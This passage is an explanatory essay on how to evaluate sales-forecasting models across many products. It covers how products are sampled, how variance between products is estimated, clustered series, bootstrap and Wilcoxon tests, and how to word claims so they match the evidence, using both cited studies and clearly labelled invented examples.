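How researchers choose the products matters as much as how many they choose. Products with five complete years of sales have all survived that long, whereas a random sample from a shop's full list would include some launched last month and some about to be discontinued. If a researcher keeps only products with long histories, her claim covers only products of that kind, however many she tests.

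A sample can also cover the right kinds of product in the wrong proportions. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, compared M5's Walmart series with those of Favorita and a Greek supermarket chain. They described each series by 42 numbers, such as its share of days without a sale, and placed it on a map of 900 squares where similar series lie close together. Only 2.5% of Favorita's series and 0.4% of the Greek chain's fell in squares with no Walmart series. They concluded that M5's findings can be relevant to various retailers, but limited this conclusion to physical stores that mainly sell groceries.

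However, a square counted as covered if it contained just one Walmart series, and the three retailers have very different mixes of demand. The last column below shows the average gain from a hypothetical model. The model lowers the error by 6% on smooth products and 4% on erratic ones, makes no difference on intermittent ones and raises the error by 1% on lumpy ones.

| Retailer | Smooth | Erratic | Intermittent | Lumpy | Average gain (invented) |
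|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 6.8% | 2.9% | 73.4% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Greek chain | 10.6% | 18.1% | 29.6% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| Favorita | 23.1% | 20.7% | 25.4% | 30.9% | 1.9% |

The model's gain within each class is the same at Favorita and Walmart, but its average gain is about five times as large at Favorita because the mix of classes differs. If a study reports gains by class, a retailer can calculate its own average by weighting each gain by that class's share of its product range. This assumes that each class has the same gain at that retailer as at the one studied, which is doubtful if one of them runs many more promotions.

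### Gain per product, gain per sale and share of wins

Let the *gain* on a product be the percentage by which the new model's error is lower than its rival's, so that a negative gain is a loss. Even for a fixed list of products, there are three reasonable ways to summarise the gains, and they can disagree. Here are 100 invented products:

| Kind of product | Number of products | Share of units sold | Gain on each |
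|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sellers | 10 | 60% | 8% |
| Medium sellers | 30 | 30% | −6% |
| Slow sellers | 60 | 10% | 1% |

The new model wins on 70 of the 100 products, but its average gain per product is −0.4% because its losses on medium sellers are larger than its gains on slow sellers. Weighted by units sold, its average gain is 3.1%.

A chain that mainly wants to reduce its total stock should look at the weighted gain. The average gain per product is better for someone who considers every product equally important, such as a supplier of spare parts. A shopkeeper who will use the model for one of her own products might care most about the share of wins, which is the chance that a randomly chosen product benefits.

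Real sales are uneven too. *Approaching sales forecasting using recurrent neural networks and transformers* (2022) reports that ten of Favorita's 54 stores bring in 40% of its sales. In the data used in *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026), most products sell little and a few sell a lot. When sales are this uneven, weighting by sales makes the average less precise. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, a weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over $1/\sum w_i^2$ products. For the 100 products above, this is 26, because ten of them have most of the weight.

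Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) report in *fev-bench* both a win rate and an average gain for each model on the 100 forecasting tasks in their benchmark. They point out that a win rate does not measure the size of the wins. A win rate averaged over all rivals also changes whenever someone adds a model to the comparison.

### How much the gain varies between products

A simple model separates what all the products have in common from what is peculiar to each:

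$$\hat g_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is the gain observed on product $i$, and $\mu$ is the mean gain over the population. The product effect $u_i$ is the long-run gain on product $i$ minus $\mu$. Its variance across products, $\tau^2$, is the *between-product variance*. The error $e_i$ comes from testing on a limited number of days, and has variance $\sigma^2/T$ if the test covers $T$ independent periods.

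The average gain over $I$ independently chosen products then has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2}{I\,T}$$

A longer test reduces only the second term, so even an endless test on one product leaves a variance of $\tau^2$. One product also can't show how large $\tau$ is. An observed gain of 2 points fits equally well with a mean of 2 and every product alike, or with a mean of −3 and this product 5 points above it.

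Now suppose a researcher tests 100 independently chosen products and finds a mean gain of 2 points and a $\tau$ of 5 points. These numbers are invented, and for the moment we ignore the error from limited test days. The standard error of the mean is $5/\sqrt{100}=0.5$, so the 95% interval for the mean gain is

$$2 \pm 1.96\times0.5$$

or about 1 to 3 points. The new model is clearly better on average. For the gain on a single new product, we have to add the variation between products to the uncertainty in the mean:

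$$2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{5^2+0.5^2}$$

This range runs from about −8 to 12 points. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the new model is less accurate on about 34% of products. Testing 10,000 products would narrow the interval for the mean gain to 1.9–2.1 points but leave the range for a new product almost unchanged.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a treatment works better in some studies than in others. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. The programmes improved scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 105, by 7.4 points on average, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 10.3. But the true effect in a comparable new study could be anywhere from 20 points better to 5 points worse.

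Siemens and colleagues suggest also reporting how often the effect is large enough to matter. For the questionnaire, they set that threshold at 5 points and expected a relevant benefit in about 65% of comparable studies and relevant harm in about 3%. In the forecasting example, a retailer might decide that a difference of less than 2 points isn't worth changing software for. The retailer should then expect a worthwhile gain on half of the products, a harmful loss on about 21% and no important difference on the other 29%.

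These shares assume that gains are normally distributed across products. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* notes that the usual range for a new study makes the same assumption. A model that fails badly on a few products would break it. With 100 precisely measured products, we can avoid the assumption by sorting the gains, leaving out the two or three at each end, and reporting the range of the rest.

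### Telling real variation from noise

In practice, researchers can't ignore the error from limited test days, because it also spreads out the observed gains. Compare two invented situations, both with a mean gain of 2 points:

| | Products differ a lot, long test | Products differ little, short test |
|---|---|---|
| Between-product standard deviation ($\tau$) | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the test error | 0 | 5 |
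| Products with an observed loss | 34% | 35% |
| Products with a true long-run loss | 34% | 2% |

The observed results look nearly the same, but in the second column almost every loss is due to chance. A product with an observed loss of 3 points there most likely has a true gain of about 1.8, because its own result is so noisy that the results for the other products are better evidence. Researchers need at least two test periods for each product to tell the two situations apart. If the gain on the same product varies widely from period to period, much of the variation between products is probably noise too. Researchers can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the variance of the test error from the variance of the observed gains.

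In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) estimate all of these quantities together. They compare classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) and use data sets in place of products. Their method allows for a different amount of noise in each data set, pulls noisy results towards the mean and gives probabilities for an unseen data set. They criticise an earlier method because its conclusions apply only to the data sets already tested.

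The estimate of $\tau$ is itself uncertain. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting an interval for it. In one of the paper's examples, with 14 studies, the estimate was 0.15 and the interval was 0 to 0.49, which is consistent with anything from identical effects to enormous differences. If we again ignore test error, an estimated $\tau$ of 5 points would have an interval of 4.4 to 5.8 with 100 products, 3.4 to 9.1 with ten and 2.6 to 31 with three. A study of three products is therefore hardly better than a study of one for predicting the result for another product.

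### How many products a test needs

To get a 95% interval that extends $w$ points on each side of the mean, a researcher needs about

$$I=\left(\frac{1.96\,\tau}{w}\right)^2$$

independent products. With a $\tau$ of 5 and a half-width of 1 point, this gives 96. Halving the width takes four times as many, or 384. If test error adds a standard deviation of 5 points to each product's result, the 96 become 192.

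MCDFN's MSE was about 0.9% lower than the plain RNN's. If that were its true mean gain over some population of products and $\tau$ were 5 points, a test on 120 products would find a significant difference only about half the time. We don't know $\tau$ for these two networks, but it could be much smaller, since they have a lot in common. A pilot test on 20 or 30 products would give a rough estimate of $\tau$.

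### Why 500 series are not 500 products

These calculations assume that the gains on different products are independent. The 500 series in the Kaggle store-item data come from only 50 items, each sold in the same 10 stores. Pagidoju writes that this gives "enough data variety to derive strong conclusions". That variety depends on how similar the gains are for the same item in different stores, and for different items in the same store.

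Suppose the total variance of the gains is 25, which again makes $\tau$ equal to 5. Of this, 15 comes from differences between items, 5 from differences between stores and 5 from the particular combination. The variance of the average gain is then

$$\frac{15}{50}+\frac{5}{10}+\frac{5}{500}=0.81$$

so the standard error is 0.9. If the 500 series were independent, it would be only 0.22. Under these invented assumptions, 500 series are worth about 31 independent ones. A mean gain of 1 point would seem clearly real if we counted series, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.4, but the correct interval is −0.8 to 2.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten stores. If the claim covers only those ten stores, we can leave out the store term, and the standard error falls to 0.56.

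Other retail data have the same structure. The VN2 competition data described in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* contain 599 series but only 297 products, in 67 stores.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows how much this can matter in real data. It analyses how long hundreds of thousands of lines of code survive in just over a hundred software projects. Dropping the assumption that lines from the same project are independent made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. The p-value for one effect rose from below $10^{-100}$ to 0.22.

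Series also depend on each other because they share the same dates. *Report on data analysis and prediction methods*, an anonymous analysis of the Kaggle data, plots six items and finds sales of each rising across the stores over the five years. A model that handles growth badly would therefore probably go wrong on hundreds of series at once. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, include such shared shocks in their model of the difference between two forecasters' losses:

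$$\Delta L_{it}=\mu_i+\lambda_i f_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

The shock $f_t$ affects all units in period $t$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly unit $i$ reacts to it. A comparison of growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 gave strong evidence of shared shocks, such as the global financial crisis.

Only more periods can average out such shocks, so a retailer with limited computing time may get a more precise estimate by testing fewer products over more months. Suppose she can run 1,200 product-months of tests, with a $\tau$ of 5 points and an independent error of 10 points per product-month. Without shared shocks, testing 1,200 products for one month would give a standard error of 0.32 points, compared with 0.58 for 100 products over twelve months. With a shared shock of 1 point per month, the standard errors would be 1.05 and 0.65,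 making the longer test more precise.

### Resampling and rank tests

Few retailers know these variances, but they can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. For the Kaggle data, resampling by item works like this:

1. Draw 50 items at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, take the results of both models in all ten stores and all test periods.
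3. Calculate the average gain.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, sort the averages, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining range is a 95% interval for the average gain that accounts for which items were sampled. Keeping an item's ten series together stops the procedure from treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence. Shchur and colleagues resample whole forecasting tasks in the same way and compare both models on the same draws, so a task that is hard for both doesn't add noise to the difference between them.

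To account for the choice of periods, we can also draw whole months with replacement in each round, using the same months for every series. Drawing months separately for each series would hide the shocks they share. If the claim also covers other stores, we should resample stores in the same way.

The method becomes unreliable when there are few groups to draw from. *Matters Arising* (2025), a comment on an economic analysis of climate change, notes that grouping the data by year accounts for shocks shared between regions but leaves fewer groups, which makes the estimate of uncertainty less reliable. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) adds that grouping by country and year together requires enough countries and enough years. With only twelve months and ten stores, the intervals may be too narrow.

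Rank tests are an alternative when a few extreme products would dominate an average. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes one gain per product, ranks the gains by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. With gains of 4, 1, −2, 6 and 3 points, the ranks of the wins add up to 13 and the single loss has rank 2. Two equally good models would give a result at least this lopsided about 19% of the time, so these five products don't show that either model is better.

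The test assumes independent products, so for the Kaggle data we should average each item's gain over its stores and enter 50 gains, not 500. Corani and colleagues warn that in large collections, differences too small to matter are easily significant. With 30,000 independent products and a $\tau$ of 5, a mean gain of 0.1 points would usually be significant.

### 54,720 forecasts for 38 houses

The number of forecasts in an evaluation can far exceed the number of independent units. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared 24 forecasting setups on daily meter readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each setup forecast the next 30 days for every home from 48 weekly origins, which makes 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts.

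Neupane treats each house as one paired observation, so the tests have a sample size of 38. Treating all 54,720 forecasts as independent would make the standard error about 38 times too small if the differences between models varied only from house to house.

Neupane ranked 24 setups across 38 houses by the quality of the whole range they forecast, for one to seven days ahead. An average of seven models had the best mean rank, 3.55 against 3.74 for the pretrained model Chronos-2, but it beat Chronos-2 in only 39% of the houses. Mean ranks also depend on how both models compare with the other 22, so a model can have the better mean rank without winning in most houses. With 38 independent houses, the 95% interval for that 39% runs from roughly 24% to 55%, and Neupane reports the two as statistically tied. With 54,720 independent forecasts, the interval would be 39% plus or minus 0.4 points,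 and Chronos-2 would seem the clear winner.

A sample of 38 houses is enough to show larger differences. The leading models had errors 20 to 25% lower than the seasonal naive forecast, and they did better than it in all 38. If the houses were a random sample from the city, we could be 95% confident that these models would do worse than the seasonal naive forecast in fewer than about 8% of similar homes.

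The houses are all in one city and share one test year. The average scaled error rose from 0.49 to 1.17 in a single week around 1 December 2024, apparently because households began heating, which none of the models predicted. Another thousand houses in Erbil would have shown the same jump, but they would not have shown whether it happens every winter.

The benchmark also shows how much a result can depend on the population. LightGBM, which four of the top five M5 teams used, beat exponential smoothing in only 11% of these houses.

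### Designing the test

A test that could support a general claim about a retailer's products might go like this:

1. Write down the population, the choice between the three targets and the smallest gain that would matter, before running any models.
2. Draw about 200 products at random from the full list. Use 100 to develop the method and hold out the other 100 until the design is final.
3. Use monthly rolling origins over at least a year, and end all training data before each forecast begins, including data from other products.
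4. Give every method the same information, and include the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing and an average of recent sales on the same weekday.
5. Train each network at least three times and average its errors within each product and period.
6. Calculate one gain per product, then report the mean with its interval, the range for a new product, and the results for each demand class.

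A local method such as MCDFN has to train on a product's own history, so a product counts as held out if nobody looked at its results while choosing the architecture or deciding how to search for settings. A global model has to pass a harder test if the retailer wants to use it on new products. It should then forecast products it was not trained on.

The computing time is manageable. Refitting all eight networks of the MCDFN study at 12 origins takes about 16 minutes per product, so three runs on each of 100 products would take about 80 hours without tuning. Someone who drops the five least promising networks or rents a few machines could finish over a weekend.

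Reporting results by demand class requires planning the sample. A random sample of 100 Walmart series would contain about seven smooth ones, and with a $\tau$ of 5 the interval for their mean gain would extend nearly 4 points each way. Taking 25 series from each class reduces that to 2 points. The researcher then has to weight the classes by their true shares to get the overall mean, and the interval for that mean widens from 1 point each way to 1.5, because only 25 series represent the large intermittent class.

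Akgun and colleagues explain that the overall mean isn't enough because two forecasters can be equally accurate overall even though each is better for some groups. There is a further reason for global models, since Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2017) argue in *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* that training one network on very different series can reduce its accuracy. They often got better results with a separate LSTM for each group of similar series.

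The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the results. If she searches the gains for a group where her model wins, an ordinary test will exaggerate the evidence. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) develops tests that correct for this. A simpler remedy is to check whether the model also wins on products from that group that she hasn't used yet.

### When there is only one series

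Sometimes a researcher has only one series because a company won't release more. She can still test her model over several periods, compare it with simple baselines, repeat the training and publish the code. Describing the product's sales pattern also helps readers judge how closely it resembles that of their own products. If she proposes a general method, she can add a few hundred randomly chosen series from the public M5 or Favorita datasets.

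Earlier tests on other products can partly make up for testing only one. Suppose they had shown that the gain of one kind of network over another varies little from product to product, with a $\tau$ of 1 point. A precisely measured gain of 6 points on one product would then suggest a gain of roughly 3 to 9 points on the next. This works only if the product wasn't chosen for its good result and the earlier tests compared similar models on similar products.

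One series is enough for a decision about that product, which doesn't depend on $\tau$ at all.

One product can also be enough to refute a universal claim. If someone says that neural networks always forecast sales better than exponential smoothing, one product on which exponential smoothing is reliably better proves them wrong. Showing that the difference is reliable still takes several test periods and training runs. But a counterexample doesn't refute a claim about averages. In the invented example with a mean gain of 2 points, about one product in three is a counterexample to "always better", even though the mean gain is positive.

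### How to word the claim

Much of the trouble comes from the present tense. "MCDFN outperforms the RNN" sounds like a statement about both methods everywhere, while "MCDFN had a lower error" makes the reader ask where and when. These wordings, all but the first of them with invented results, match the claim to the evidence:

- **One product, one test period:** "On the daily sales of one product at a Bangladeshi retailer, MCDFN's MSE in the second half of 2017 was 0.9% lower than a plain RNN's. We have not measured how much this difference varies between training runs, periods or products."
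- **One product, several periods:** "Over 24 monthly tests on this product, the new model's error was 3% lower on average (95% interval 1 to 5%). We recommend it for this product while demand remains similar."
- **Many products, not chosen at random:** "On the 100 best-selling products of this chain, the new model's error was 2% lower on average in 2025. Slower sellers may give different results."
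- **A random sample of products:** "For products this chain sold throughout 2025, we estimate that the new model lowers the error by 2% on average (95% interval 1 to 3%). On a single product from the same range, we expect anything from an 8% higher to a 12% lower error, and a higher error on about a third of products."

The last wording is the broadest of the four, but it still covers only one chain and one year. To extend it to retailers in general, researchers would have to sample retailers too, because 30,000 products from one chain are a sample of only one retailer.
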